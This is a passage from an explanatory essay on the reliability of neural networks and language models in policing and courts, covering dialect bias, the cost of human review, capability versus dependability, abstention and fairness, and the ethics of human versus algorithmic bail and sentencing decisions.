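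Chen and colleagues also warned that the network might learn past discrimination, fail on new kinds of crime and lead judges to rely on it too much. They worried about robustness because details such as the amount stolen appear in many formats, and because rare words, including people's names, might disturb the prediction. They recommended using the system only after a judge had decided, as one anonymous reviewer alongside the other judges who review the sentence. The prediction could then prompt a second look at an unusual sentence without influencing the first judge.

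### When irrelevant details change the judgement

A defendant's name or way of speaking should not affect a sentence. Relins and Birks cite *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), which found that language models judge people more harshly for using African American English. This bias is hard to notice in practice because the prompt need not mention race. For example, a transcript of a police interview contains the suspect's dialect.

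Training a model to avoid prejudiced answers may not remove its biases. Relins and Birks also describe *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025), which used indirect tests adapted from psychology on models that do well on standard tests of bias. It found that the models still associated race with criminality and with weapons, and that these associations affected later decisions. A police force that asks a supplier whether its model has passed a bias test would therefore learn less than it might expect.

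A model can be unstable without favouring any group. Suppose researchers write two versions of 1,000 case descriptions, changing only the defendant's name, and ask a model to sentence the defendant in each. In 30 pairs the second name adds six months to the sentence, and in another 30 it removes six months. The average difference is zero, so a test for bias would find nothing wrong, even though the sentence changed for no legal reason in 6 percent of cases.

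To interpret that 6 percent, the researchers would also have to submit identical descriptions twice. If 5 percent of the identical pairs received different sentences, most of the variation would come from the random choice of tokens. They could remove this randomness by making the software always choose the most probable token, but each defendant's sentence would still depend on the wording of his file. They would have to repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model, just as a police force would have to repeat a stress test on a retrained gun detector.

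### Does checking mean doing the work again?

Relins and Birks argue that human review, the usual answer to all these failures, cannot work for many of the tasks that police want to give to language models. With a narrow tool, such as a face search, the software produces a score and the officer decides what it means in light of everything else she knows. But when a language model analyses a file of evidence, it does the officer's own job. To find a mistake in the analysis, she has to know the correct analysis already, in which case she did not need the model, or work it out herself, which repeats the task that the model was supposed to save her. A force therefore cannot have both a thorough review and the full saving of time.

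They add that the quality of the prose is a poor guide to the quality of the analysis. They cite an experiment with 19 language models and nearly 77,000 people, in which the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The experiment tested political persuasion, so it does not establish that polished police summaries contain more errors than clumsy ones. It does give reviewers a reason not to trust a summary just because it is well written.

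The argument is strong for open-ended judgements, but it depends on the assumption that checking a text takes about as much work as producing it, and checking often takes less. It would have taken a minute to look up the invented West Ham match, and another to look up the judgment that the prosecutor cited in the High Court.

Suppose an officer needs two hours to read the transcript of a long interview and one hour to summarise it. A model produces a summary in a minute, with a page reference for each of its 30 facts. If each reference takes a minute to check, the officer finishes in about half an hour and saves two and a half hours. She will find any invented quotation this way, but not what the summary has left out. To find omissions she must read the transcript, which takes two hours and reduces her saving to an hour at most. She still avoids writing the summary, but she saves far less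 time than the supplier is likely to have promised.

Some reviewers also know what happened before they read the draft. An officer who made a traffic stop can tell that a report is wrong if it says someone turned into a frog, and a victim can check a draft statement against her own memory. Dolan and Hill note that police may properly write a statement for a witness, who must then read it, or hear it read, and adopt it as true. Relins and Birks would call the model redundant in such cases. But someone still has to write up what happened, and typing is much of what officers want to avoid. The check is weaker if the draft changes what the person remembers, or if she signs it because it sounds more official than her own words.

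Neither kind of quick check works for a risk assessment. Suppose a model reads a file on domestic abuse and concludes that the danger to a woman is moderate. An officer can confirm each date and quotation in half an hour, but the conclusion may still be wrong because the model gave too little weight to one threat. The officer can't look up how much that threat matters. Relins and Birks describe a similar gap in programming, where success should be easiest to check. Code written by language models often passed its automatic tests but was still unfit for use. Their argument holds for judgements of this kind. They recommend that police stop using general-purpose models in operations until researchers have tested them on specific policing tasks.

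Checking may also take more work over time. In a report covered by LBC's *Junior police officers told to 'do their own legwork'*, Marina Ahmad, a member of the London Assembly, argues that officers become experts partly by spending hours on the evidence that AI now sorts for them. An experienced detective might see at once that a summary has misread a drug dealer's slang, but a recruit who has always worked from summaries would have to look up every phrase or trust the model. Ahmad recommends that newer officers keep doing some of this work by hand, though this would give up some of the time the software saves.

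## Can better engineering remove the brittleness?

There are good reasons to expect networks to fail less often, which would leave people with less to check. A larger image network trained on far more photographs handled pixelated pictures much better than the standard ResNet-50, and Cognitec's face-search software made far fewer false matches in 2024 than in 2018 for the group it performed worst on. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from over 100 experts, concludes that general-purpose systems, including language models, have generally become more reliable since January 2025 and are less likely to hallucinate.

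More data helps partly because it contains more rare cases. If one photograph in 100,000 shows someone holding out a shiny food packet, a collection of a million will contain about ten and a collection of a billion about 10,000. A large network that already gets the common images right can still lower its loss by learning the rare ones, and 10,000 examples give it far more to learn from than ten.

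Development also seems to be speeding up. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying how Anthropic develops its Claude models. It found that the models' scores on a benchmark index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. This weakens the argument that a police force that finds a model too brittle today need only wait.

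### Capability and dependability

A model can become capable of a task long before it can do it reliably. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures tasks by how long they take a human expert. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which a fitted curve predicts it will succeed half the time, and its 80 percent horizon is the length at which the same curve predicts it will succeed 80 percent of the time. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80 percent horizon of only 25 minutes, according to METR figures passed on by a forum user, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*.

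The curve also gives a rough estimate of how short a task must be to meet a stricter standard. Because the curve is logistic, each halving of task length multiplies the odds of success by a fixed factor. The odds are 1 to 1 at 137 minutes and 4 to 1 at 25 minutes, which is about 2.45 halvings, so the factor is about 1.76. Reaching 99 to 1, or 99% success, would take about 8.1 halvings from 137 minutes, which shortens the task to about half a minute.

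This is only an illustration. METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for the systems than two-minute tasks, so a single smooth curve fits that range badly.

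The same figures give some support to the optimists. METR finds that the 50 and 80 percent horizons have grown at similar rates, and expects the same of stricter horizons. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. At that pace, the 80 percent horizon would reach 137 minutes, GPT-5's 50 percent horizon, about ten months after the 50 percent horizon did, and the 99 percent horizon would take nearly three years. Systems would then still become dependable, but later than they became capable.

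But these are mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. None is a justice task, and METR found that models did worse on messier work. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), includes more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Weighing the evidence in a case file is probably more like these tasks than like fixing a program. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) makes a related argument from OpenAI's data on its own research work. The length of task that OpenAI's models could complete with 80 percent success grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations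 from METR's chart predicted.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured dependability more directly. They gave 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions and introduced technical faults. Their consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. A model that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, because both are predictable. A model that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36.

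Over those 24 months, the models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable overall. Reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely at all on the general ones. The models coped well with technical faults, but many still did worse when someone merely reworded the instructions. The two sets of tasks cover a small part of what models do, and better supporting software might have made the models more reliable. Even so, the results are a reason for a police force not to assume that models will become dependable as they become more capable.

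### Training on altered images

If a gun detector performs poorly in rain, its developers can add rain to the training images by filming in bad weather or altering existing pictures. This often works for the condition they add, but it doesn't help with conditions they haven't thought of, and it cannot restore detail missing from the picture. A face that covers only a few pixels may match thousands of people, no matter how the network was trained.

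Adversarial training applies the same idea to deliberate attacks. Developers search for changes that fool the network, add the altered images to the training data with the correct labels, and repeat. In the earlier single-layer example, an attacker who changed each of 10,000 pixels by 0.02 could lower z from 1 to −1. Suppose adversarial training reduces the mean absolute weight from 0.01 to 0.002 and leaves z at 1 for the original image. The same attack then lowers z by only 0.4, to 0.6, so the answer stays the same.

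This is a proof because no change of 0.02 or less per pixel can lower z any further. But an attacker who changes each pixel by 0.1 can lower z by 2 again, and turning a crisp packet towards the light changes many pixels by more than 0.1. The proof covers only a precisely defined set of small changes, and a camera in a school corridor also records large changes that a guard would find trivial.

### Confidence scores and unfamiliar inputs

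Recalibration corrects a network's confidence scores, which helps anyone who has to interpret them, but it doesn't correct the answers. A face-search system that was right in 80 percent of searches and reported 80 percent confidence every time would be perfectly calibrated, but a detective couldn't use its scores to tell which answers were wrong.

A reviewer who looks for errors by checking the answers with low confidence scores needs wrong answers to score lower than right ones, a property called discrimination. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on the customer-service tasks, but not on the general assistant tasks, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones. A supplier's claim that its model is well calibrated is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer can safely concentrate on the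 low scores.

Developers can also add a separate check for inputs unlike the training data. It may catch obvious misfits, such as the photographs of house numbers that a network classified with high confidence as animals and vehicles. Errors from shortcuts are harder to catch because every part of the image can resemble the training data, as when a gun detector labels a phone in an outstretched hand as a gun.

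A sensitive check also creates work. If it rejects 5 percent of ordinary images, somebody at a school that processes 10,000 images a day has to look at 500 extra images.

### Refusing poor pictures

An image-quality gate rejects a picture before the search if the face is too small, too blurred or turned too far from the camera. It might have stopped the search that led police from restaurant footage to Robert Dillon. A gate is one form of abstention, in which a system gives no answer when its input or its confidence falls below a set standard.

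Suppose police run 1,000 face searches and 80 return the wrong person, an error rate of 8 percent. Engineers then set the software to reject the 300 lowest-quality pictures, which had produced 60 of the errors. That leaves 20 errors in 700 searches, or 2.9 percent. But the software also rejects 240 pictures that would have returned the right person, and somebody has to decide what to do with all 300. If detectives compare those faces by eye and get 60 wrong, there are 80 errors again.

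The gate lowers the error rate only if errors are more common among the pictures it refuses than among the rest. If errors are equally common in good and poor pictures, refusing 300 of the 1,000 searches removes 24 of the 80 errors and leaves 56 in 700, which is still 8 percent. If most of the errors are confident matches on clear pictures, the gate might remove only 10. That would leave 70 errors in 700 searches, and the error rate would rise to 10 percent.

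This could easily happen with faces, since Cuellar and colleagues found that false positives were most common with the highest-quality images. Rejecting low-quality images guards against networks that give high scores to tiny or blurred faces, but it does little to protect against a close lookalike.

### Who gets refused

Abstention can also widen the gap in error rates between groups. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 searches are for people in group A and 200 are for people in group B, with 40 errors in each group. The error rates are then 5 and 20 percent. If the system refuses 200 searches in group A, which removes 38 errors, and 100 in group B, which removes 22, the overall error rate falls to 2.9 percent, as before. Group A's rate falls to 0.3 percent (2 in 600), but group B's falls only to 18 percent (18 in 100). The system also refuses half of the searches in group B, compared with a quarter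 in group A.

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues found this pattern in real data in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020). They tested networks on five image and text datasets with misleading cues that a network can use as shortcuts. Average accuracy rose in all five as the networks answered fewer cases. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, answering only half the cases raised accuracy from 65 to 75 percent for the worst-off group, but from 77 to 95 percent for the next worst-off group. In a task of identifying hair colour in photographs, where gender was the misleading cue, accuracy for the worst-off group fell. Within that group, the network was more likely to be wrong when it was more confident.

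The worst-off groups had unusually many confident errors, which a confidence threshold lets through. Abstention helped every group when Jones and colleagues first trained the networks with a method that made accuracy similar across groups. Developers need to know each training example's group to use this method, and often they do not. The networks were small by current standards and none searched for faces, so a supplier would have to measure the effect in its own product.

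In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) imagine a sentencing tool that abstains, withholding its prediction of reoffending from the judge when the prediction is uncertain. If women or people from ethnic minorities are under-represented in the training data, the tool may withhold predictions about them more often, so judges would decide more of their cases without a prediction. Whether this harms them depends on how well judges decide without the tool.

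Sargeant and colleagues prefer to show the judge every prediction and mark the uncertain ones with a yellow flag, which they think is easier to defend under British equality law. They do not claim that flags improve decisions. A judge might follow the prediction despite the flag, or treat the flag as a reason to impose a strict sentence on someone the tool rated as low risk.

### Simpler and narrower tools

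For some tasks, developers can avoid opaque networks. Relins and Birks cite Rudin's 2019 work for the option of choosing a model that is interpretable by design instead of trying to explain an opaque one afterwards. This suits risk assessment, where the input is a short record and each entry means something on its own, so a lawyer can ask why a missed court date adds two points. The loss of accuracy seems small, since the transparent Public Safety Assessment predicts rearrest about as well as the proprietary COMPAS.

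Images are different because a single pixel means almost nothing. A developer could publish 10,000 weights, one for each pixel, but nobody could say why pixel 4,217 should count towards a gun, and moving the gun slightly would shift it onto other pixels. Free text has a similar problem. "I'll kill you" may be a threat or a joke, so no fixed number of points would be right.

When no interpretable model can do the job, Relins and Birks recommend a narrow tool over a general-purpose model, if the data and expertise to build one are available. Because a narrow tool's task has a defined correct answer, its developers can measure its errors and compare them between groups. One police force's results can then be useful to another force that uses the tool for the same task.

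Relins and Birks would treat a whole system as general-purpose if any step in it uses a general-purpose model. If a language model reads a defendant's file and fills in the number of previous assaults for a points table, the lawyer can still redo the sum on paper, but the number of assaults may be wrong because the model misread the file.

Narrow tools can still be brittle, as gun detectors and face searches are. A small network trained on only a few thousand pictures may well be more brittle than a large one with broader training. Developers can often get some of the advantages of both narrow tools and broad training by further training a large image network for one task with one measurable output.

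### Monitoring after deployment

Some failures appear only in use, as Bengio and colleagues point out, so testing has to continue after a system goes live. Suppose guards at the invented school usually reject 20 alerts a day, and the number rises to 60 after the school replaces its cameras. The school learns that something is wrong even though nobody predicted the cause. But monitoring finds errors only after they happen, and only if somebody recognises them, so it usually won't reveal missed guns or false matches that end in guilty pleas.

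A clean test record is also weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. If a system's true error rate is one in 10,000, the chance that it makes no errors in 3,000 randomly chosen cases is 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 74 percent. At a school with 10,000 images a day, the same system would make about one error a day. Even this estimate assumes that future images come from the same source as the test images.

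Mathematical proof cannot yet fill this gap, because a proof needs an exact description of the inputs it covers. An engineer can describe every image within 0.02 of a given one, but not everything a pupil might carry, in every position and every kind of light. Bengio and colleagues similarly find that no combination of methods ensures that general-purpose systems are as reliable as critical uses require. Engineers can make abrupt failures rarer, but they cannot yet certify that a network used on a street or in a school will have none.

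## Why should a person decide, if people also make mistakes?

Engineers cannot rule out abrupt failures, so many people want a human being to control decisions about arrest, detention and punishment. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Neural networks sometimes fail in ways that are hard to foresee.
2. In criminal justice, a wrong decision does grave harm that is hard to undo.
3. A person can notice what the network misses.
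4. Therefore a person should control the decision.

The experiments with pixelated photographs and reworded prompts support the first statement for image networks and language models, but not for points tables such as the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). People also fail in ways that are hard to foresee. *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021) reviews the evidence on American judges. When Louisiana State University's football team unexpectedly lost, judges in the state gave sentences about 6 percent longer, and the effect was larger among judges who had studied there. When it was 10 degrees warmer, immigration judges were 7 percent less likely to rule for the applicant.

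The harm is grave, as Jalil Richardson's case showed, but a judge who jails the wrong person without software does the same harm. The severity of the harm is a reason to use whichever method makes the fewest serious mistakes, but it doesn't show which method that is.

The argument therefore depends on whether a person can notice what the network misses. This is an empirical question, and the answer varies with the task. Security staff at Kenwood High School saw at once that a student had no gun, but the restaurant manager in Robert Dillon's case picked the same wrong man as the software.

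### When a reviewer adds errors

A reviewer who catches some of a system's errors can still make the results worse, because she may also overturn correct decisions. Suppose a system gets 10 of 1,000 cases wrong. A reviewer corrects six of those, but she also overturns 1 percent of the 990 correct decisions, or about 10. The court ends up with about 14 errors instead of 10.

Let e be the system's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and w the share of its correct decisions that she spoils. Her review reduces the number of errors only if

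c × e > w × (1 − e)

As a system becomes more accurate, a reviewer can wrongly change fewer of its correct decisions before she does more harm than good. If she corrects 60 percent of the errors and the system is wrong in 20 percent of cases, she can wrongly change up to 15 percent of the correct decisions. If the system is wrong in 1 percent of cases, the limit is about 0.6 percent.

People have information that software lacks. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the examples of a defendant's remorse and a gang tattoo, which a judge can see but a risk instrument's data may not record. But the judge also sees things that predict little or nothing, such as the defendant's demeanour, and may be tired. Ludwig and Mullainathan describe the algorithm's dataset as longer, because it covers far more past cases, and the judge's as wider, because it includes more facts about the current case.

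A wider view of a case helps some judges and misleads others. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges who could depart from an algorithm's bail recommendations. Some did better than the algorithm, and they were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although this was a poor guide to whether someone would miss court or offend.

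### What is different about criminal justice

Mistakes are also harder to correct at a second hearing when both judges rely on the same software. Suppose 100 judges each misjudge 5 percent of defendants, independently of one another. A defendant misjudged by one judge has a 95 percent chance of a correct decision from a second. If all 100 judges instead follow one system that misjudges 5 percent of defendants, the total number of errors is the same, but a misjudged defendant gets the same wrong answer at a second hearing.

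A shared tool can reach many people. According to Ludwig and Mullainathan, the places that used the PSA in 2021 included four whole states and were home to more than 66 million people. One advantage, they point out, is that a fault in an algorithm is easier to diagnose and repair than a fault in human psychology. A corrected weight can take effect in every court on the same day, much faster than anyone could retrain 100 judges, but only after someone has found the fault.

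In criminal justice, the mistake of jailing a harmless defendant is especially hard to find. If a court releases a defendant who then commits a robbery, the police may arrest him and expose the error. But nobody ever learns that a defendant the court jailed would have caused no trouble if released. A court that jails too many harmless people can therefore look successful, and so can a program trained on its records.

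The two errors also differ in how much harm they do. Suppose that releasing someone who commits a crime is r times as bad as jailing someone who would not have committed one. To minimise the expected harm from its errors, a court should jail a defendant with risk p if p × r > 1 − p, or equivalently p > 1/(1 + r). If the errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent. It drops to 20 percent if the wrongful release is four times as bad, and rises to 80 percent if the wrongful detention is four times as bad. A method that makes fewer errors overall can still be worse if more of its errors are of the more harmful kind.

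Finally, the person affected is entitled to challenge the decision. The Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution gives defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. Ludwig and Mullainathan argue that software makes this eighteenth-century right harder to exercise, because many algorithms are not public and the defence cannot examine them.

### The case against judges

The main argument against having a person decide is that people decide so badly that machines would do better. Solove and Matsumi call this the "Awful Human Argument" in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*. They reject it, but the evidence that people decide badly is strong.

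In 1977 and 1978, judges in Essex County, New Jersey, recorded how likely they thought 960 defendants were to reoffend. Ludwig and Mullainathan report that the correlation between these predictions and what the defendants did over the next 20 years was only about 0.2, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. Judges also disagree with one another. In New York City, the most lenient fifth of judges released defendants before trial nearly 25 percentage points more often than the strictest fifth, even though chance largely determined which judge a defendant got.

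Judges may also use much less information than they think. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite an experiment on bail decisions in which a simple two-factor rule best described how three-quarters of the participants decided. That weakens the idea that a judge, unlike a points table, weighs each defendant's whole situation.

Experiments with members of the public have had mixed results. A well-known study from 2018 found that people with no legal training predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) and got nearly the same result. But algorithms beat people on three other datasets, and the gap was particularly large when participants were not told after each answer whether they were right. Judges seldom get such prompt feedback, and they get none for the people they jail.

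### A simulated bail court

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) is the most influential comparison of an algorithm with real judges. The researchers chose bail because the decision is supposed to depend on a prediction. In New York, the law directed judges assessing risk to consider whether a defendant would fail to appear in court. Sentencing also depends on blame and remorse, so an algorithm that predicts only reoffending leaves out much of what the judge has to decide.

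The researchers trained a program to predict missed court dates from defendants' records. They used gradient boosted trees, a method that builds a series of small decision trees, each designed to correct the errors of the ones before it. Comparing the program with the judges was difficult because nobody knows whether the jailed defendants would have missed court if released. The researchers could not safely assume that these defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records, since the judges may have jailed them because of something the records omit.

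Their solution relied on some judges being more lenient than others. In an invented example, lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants, and 18 of those miss court. Strict judges release 80 of 100, and 15 miss court. Because cases were assigned more or less at random, both groups of judges see similar defendants. The researchers can take the 90 people the lenient judges released and use the program to pick the 10 riskiest for jail. If seven of those 10 missed court, the remaining 80 include only 11 who did, compared with 15 for the strict judges. Every outcome in this comparison is on record because the lenient judges released all 90.

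These comparisons showed that the program ranked defendants by risk more accurately than the judges did. To estimate what would happen if it made every decision, the researchers also had to make assumptions about people whom even the most lenient judges had jailed, so they tried several. In their simulation, the program could reduce crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or reduce the number jailed by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime. It could reduce racial disparities at the same time.

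The judges had particular trouble with the riskiest defendants. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the judges released people with a predicted risk of 75 percent almost as often as people with a risk of 48 percent. They seem to have given too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of something minor and jail low-risk people accused of something serious. Stricter judges jailed extra defendants from all levels of risk, not just the next riskiest. Even a program trained to imitate the judges did better than they did, presumably because it copied their general habits without their day-to-day inconsistency.

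In these figures, "crime" mostly means failing to appear in court, which may happen because someone could not get the day off work. Ludwig and Mullainathan say that the program also did better than judges on rearrest and violence, which makes the result more convincing. But in the simulation the program's decision always takes effect, whereas in practice judges often override such advice. The first randomised field trial of a risk score found no significant change in judges' errors.

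The New York simulation's result does not apply to every algorithm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe another study in which the PSA's recommendations, taken alone, misclassified more defendants than judges did without it. The recommendations were also harsher and would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often. A court that buys a risk instrument because of the New York simulation may therefore get one that performs worse than its own judges.

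### Testing whether a judge has made a mistake

A judge who releases more high-risk defendants than an algorithm would might care more about liberty. To call the judge's decisions mistaken, we have to separate what judges want from what they predict. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) develops a statistical test to separate the two and applies it to pretrial decisions in New York City.

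As a simplified example, suppose a judge releases some younger defendants, and half of them miss court. He also releases 80 of 100 older defendants, and four miss court. A more lenient colleague releases all 100 of her older defendants, and 10 miss court. If defendants are assigned to judges at random, about six of the 20 older people he jailed, or 30 percent, would have missed court. He therefore released younger defendants with a 50 percent risk of missing court while jailing older ones with a 30 percent risk.

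His preferences cannot explain this if he thinks a missed court date is equally bad whatever the defendant's age. A lenient judge would set a higher risk threshold than a strict one, but either would jail the defendants above it and release those below. Private information cannot explain it either. If he had judged each defendant's risk correctly, everyone he released would be less risky than everyone he jailed, so the released group could not have the higher average risk.

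Rambachan estimates that at least 20 percent of the judges make systematic mistakes of prediction, as Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports. The true share may be higher, since the test cannot detect every mistake. But the estimate does not show that the other judges should be replaced. Rambachan simulated replacing human decisions with the average of two models, a random forest and an elastic net, a form of regression that keeps the weights small. The results improved when the models replaced only the decisions in which judges made systematic mistakes. When the models replaced every decision, whether the results improved depended on how bad one considers each kind of error.

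Neither this model nor the one used by Kleinberg and colleagues is a neural network. Both use a short list of facts about a defendant, and the researchers tested them on cases from the same city as the training data. The results are good evidence that judges make avoidable mistakes, but not that a court could trust a neural network with a blurred photograph or a bundle of witness statements.

### Comparing machines with actual courts

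The legal scholar Vincent Chiao argues that we should compare computers with existing courts, rather than with an ideal that no court has achieved. If a program gives different sentences in 5 percent of identical cases, for example, we need to know how often judges do the same before we can call that unacceptable.

*Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing*, a chapter in the same book as Chiao's, accepts that a small improvement on current practice can be worth making, but argues that we cannot recognise an improvement without some idea of our aim. It asks whether a human or a machine is better able to make a legitimate decision, and legitimacy depends on more than accuracy. The law supplied much of the aim for bail decisions in New York, but people disagree about whether sentencing should prevent crime, give offenders what they deserve or repair the harm.

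Solove and Matsumi object to comparing people with machines because, they say, the two differ in kind rather than in quality. A machine needs facts in a form it can process, so automating a decision gives more weight to things that are easy to count and less to emotion and moral judgement. This is a serious objection for sentencing, where remorse may matter but is hard to measure. The objection is weaker for a narrow prediction, because the simulations suggest that some of what judges add is noise.

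### Could a program pass sentence?

Thomsen (2020), in *Iudicium ex Machinae*, defends automated sentencing in principle. He argues that, all else being equal, we should use a properly designed program because it would come closer to the just sentence than human judges do, and we have a moral reason to use whichever method comes closest.

The program he has in mind is not a neural network. He says machine learning works well when we know the right answer for many past examples. We can train a program to predict rain because we know which days it rained. But we do not know which past sentences were just, and he thinks courts have punished people too harshly for decades. A network trained on their records would repeat the injustice more consistently. The Chinese network that predicted prison terms has the same problem.

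Thomsen would instead have people write the rules by hand, based on a theory of just punishment. A judge would still decide whether there were mitigating circumstances and enter the answer, and the program would calculate what difference it made. The theory determines which of a case's countless features matter, and a computer is then better than a person at weighing many of them together.

This design lets Thomsen answer several common objections. The program would need no more private information than a judge does. The government could publish the program's code, and if the rules were too complicated to follow, a judge who applied the same theory would face the same complexity. The program would not copy bias from past sentences, because nobody would train it on them. It could still treat groups unequally if, for instance, police arrested members of one group more often and so gave them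 longer criminal records, but so could a judge who took records into account.

People disagree about which theory of punishment is right, and Thomsen suggests a way to allow for that. Suppose we give three theories probabilities of 45, 30 and 25 percent, and they recommend 30, 180 and 135 days in prison. The weighted average is

0.45 × 30 + 0.30 × 180 + 0.25 × 135 ≈ 101 days

He notes that this is too simple, because under many theories an excessive sentence is much worse than a lenient one, which would change the answer. A bigger difficulty is that most theories do not produce a number of days. They may imply that robbery deserves more punishment than theft without settling whether a particular robbery deserves two years or four.

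Thomsen's own main worry is political. Politicians often win votes by promising harsher punishment, but judges can soften the results in individual cases. If sentencing were automated, a government would probably write harsh rules into the program to win votes, and no judge would be left to moderate them. He concludes that automated sentencing may be right in theory but that perhaps we ought not to try it.

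His proposal also depends on a judge entering the facts. If a language model did it instead, brittleness would return through the inputs.

### Punishment as condemnation

Some arguments for a human judge would hold even if the machine were just as good. *Justice by Algorithm*, a paper on the ethics of sentencing, describes two hypothetical judges. Judge Judy considers each case and chooses a sentence. Judge Joe always follows the recommendation of a program that is as good as Judy at finding the right sentence. The paper asks whether Joe's court lacks anything of value.

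Its answer is that Joe's sentences do not condemn anyone. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that punishment expresses a community's disapproval, which is why a prison sentence differs from a parking fine. Through the sentence, the community also tells the victim that it takes her rights seriously. The length is part of the message, which the philosopher Robert Nozick put as "this is how wrong what you did was". But condemnation requires someone to condemn. Joe has not thought about whether this robbery was worse than the last one, so he expresses no view about it when he gives a longer sentence.

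We could still blame Joe if he used a bad program. *Justice by Algorithm* says he lacks another kind of responsibility for the sentence, which philosophers call attributability. An action is attributable to someone if it reflects their own judgement and others can ask them to justify it. Joe can justify his decision to use the program, but he can't justify the four-year sentence.

One solution is to require judges to decide for themselves and treat the program's answer only as advice. According to the paper, this may not be reliable, since judges may not understand the program or may trust it too much. The paper proposes a weaker requirement, "meaningful public control", adapted from the debate about autonomous weapons. Somebody who acts for the political community must have the power and willingness to make the sentencing decisions, but that person need not be the judge. For example, officials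 at a public agency could condemn robbers by designing a program that gives robbery a certain sentence.

Thomsen's handwritten rules could satisfy this requirement. A private company's secret formula probably could not, unless a public body closely controlled what went into it. A neural network would also have difficulty, because its weights come from training and no official chose them. The paper suggests that better ways of explaining such models might help.

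A supporter of automation can reply that requiring a person to deliver condemnation can make sentences less just. Suppose a biased judge gives someone eight months when a program would have given the just sentence of six. The defendant may reasonably ask why he should spend two extra months in prison so that a person can deliver the community's condemnation. *Justice by Algorithm* avoids this question by assuming that the program and the judge are equally good, so it shows that condemnation by a person has value, but not how much accuracy we should give up for it.

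The philosopher Tommie Shelby argues that a state that shares responsibility for the conditions behind a crime may lack the standing to condemn it, and might do better to use punishment only to contain violence. *Justice by Algorithm* replies that public officials should keep control of decisions even in such a state, because the injustice is easier to see when they have to decide openly.

The argument also applies to only part of criminal justice. A bail judge should not condemn a defendant, because the law presumes the defendant innocent, and a detective searching for a face is not condemning anybody. The argument therefore supports human control of sentencing, where neural networks are still rare, but not of investigation, where police use them most.

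### A right to a human decision

Condemnation matters mainly to the community and the victim. The accused may have a separate claim to a decision by a human, whatever the error rates. Some laws grant a limited right of this kind, but the moral claim does not depend on them. On this view, a person who may lose his liberty should be able to address somebody who can understand his reasons, change her mind and answer for the result.

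A machine may sometimes be better than a person at giving reasons that can be challenged. Thomsen notes that people often explain their own decisions inaccurately, whereas anyone can check whether a published program followed its rules. This argument fails for neural networks, including language models, because nobody can check their reasons in this way.

People make mistakes, but they can hear an explanation that a form leaves out. Suppose a defendant missed a court date because she was giving birth, and the form records only "failed to appear: 1". A person can see that this should not count against her even if no rule covers it. A program with fixed inputs cannot take the explanation into account unless somebody changes the entry. This supports a right to have a person reconsider the decision, but it is less clear that a person must make it in the first place.

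Courts don't always provide much of a hearing either. Ludwig and Mullainathan report that 90 to 95 percent of American convictions come from plea bargains, in which the prosecutor has great influence over the sentence. A right to a human decision would do little for a defendant if the person deciding spent only two minutes on the case.

Some defendants might not want a person to decide their case. *Justice by Algorithm* mentions the writer Pamela McCorduck's suggestion that members of disadvantaged groups may prefer an impartial computer to a possibly prejudiced judge. If the right to a human decision belongs to the accused, he could presumably waive it. Meaningful public control protects the community's interest, so a defendant could not waive it.

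### If engineers cured the brittleness

If engineers built networks that failed on strange inputs no more often than a careful expert, the argument for human review based on unforeseen failures would be much weaker, and review could easily become harmful. Suppose a system were wrong in one case in 10,000 and a reviewer corrected 60 percent of its errors. Her review would do more good than harm only if she wrongly changed fewer than about six in every 100,000 correct decisions.

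Even with today's networks, that argument supports an independent check more than a human one. Software could have made the fingerprint check that cleared Jason Killinger, whereas a person who sees the same resemblance that a face search found adds little.

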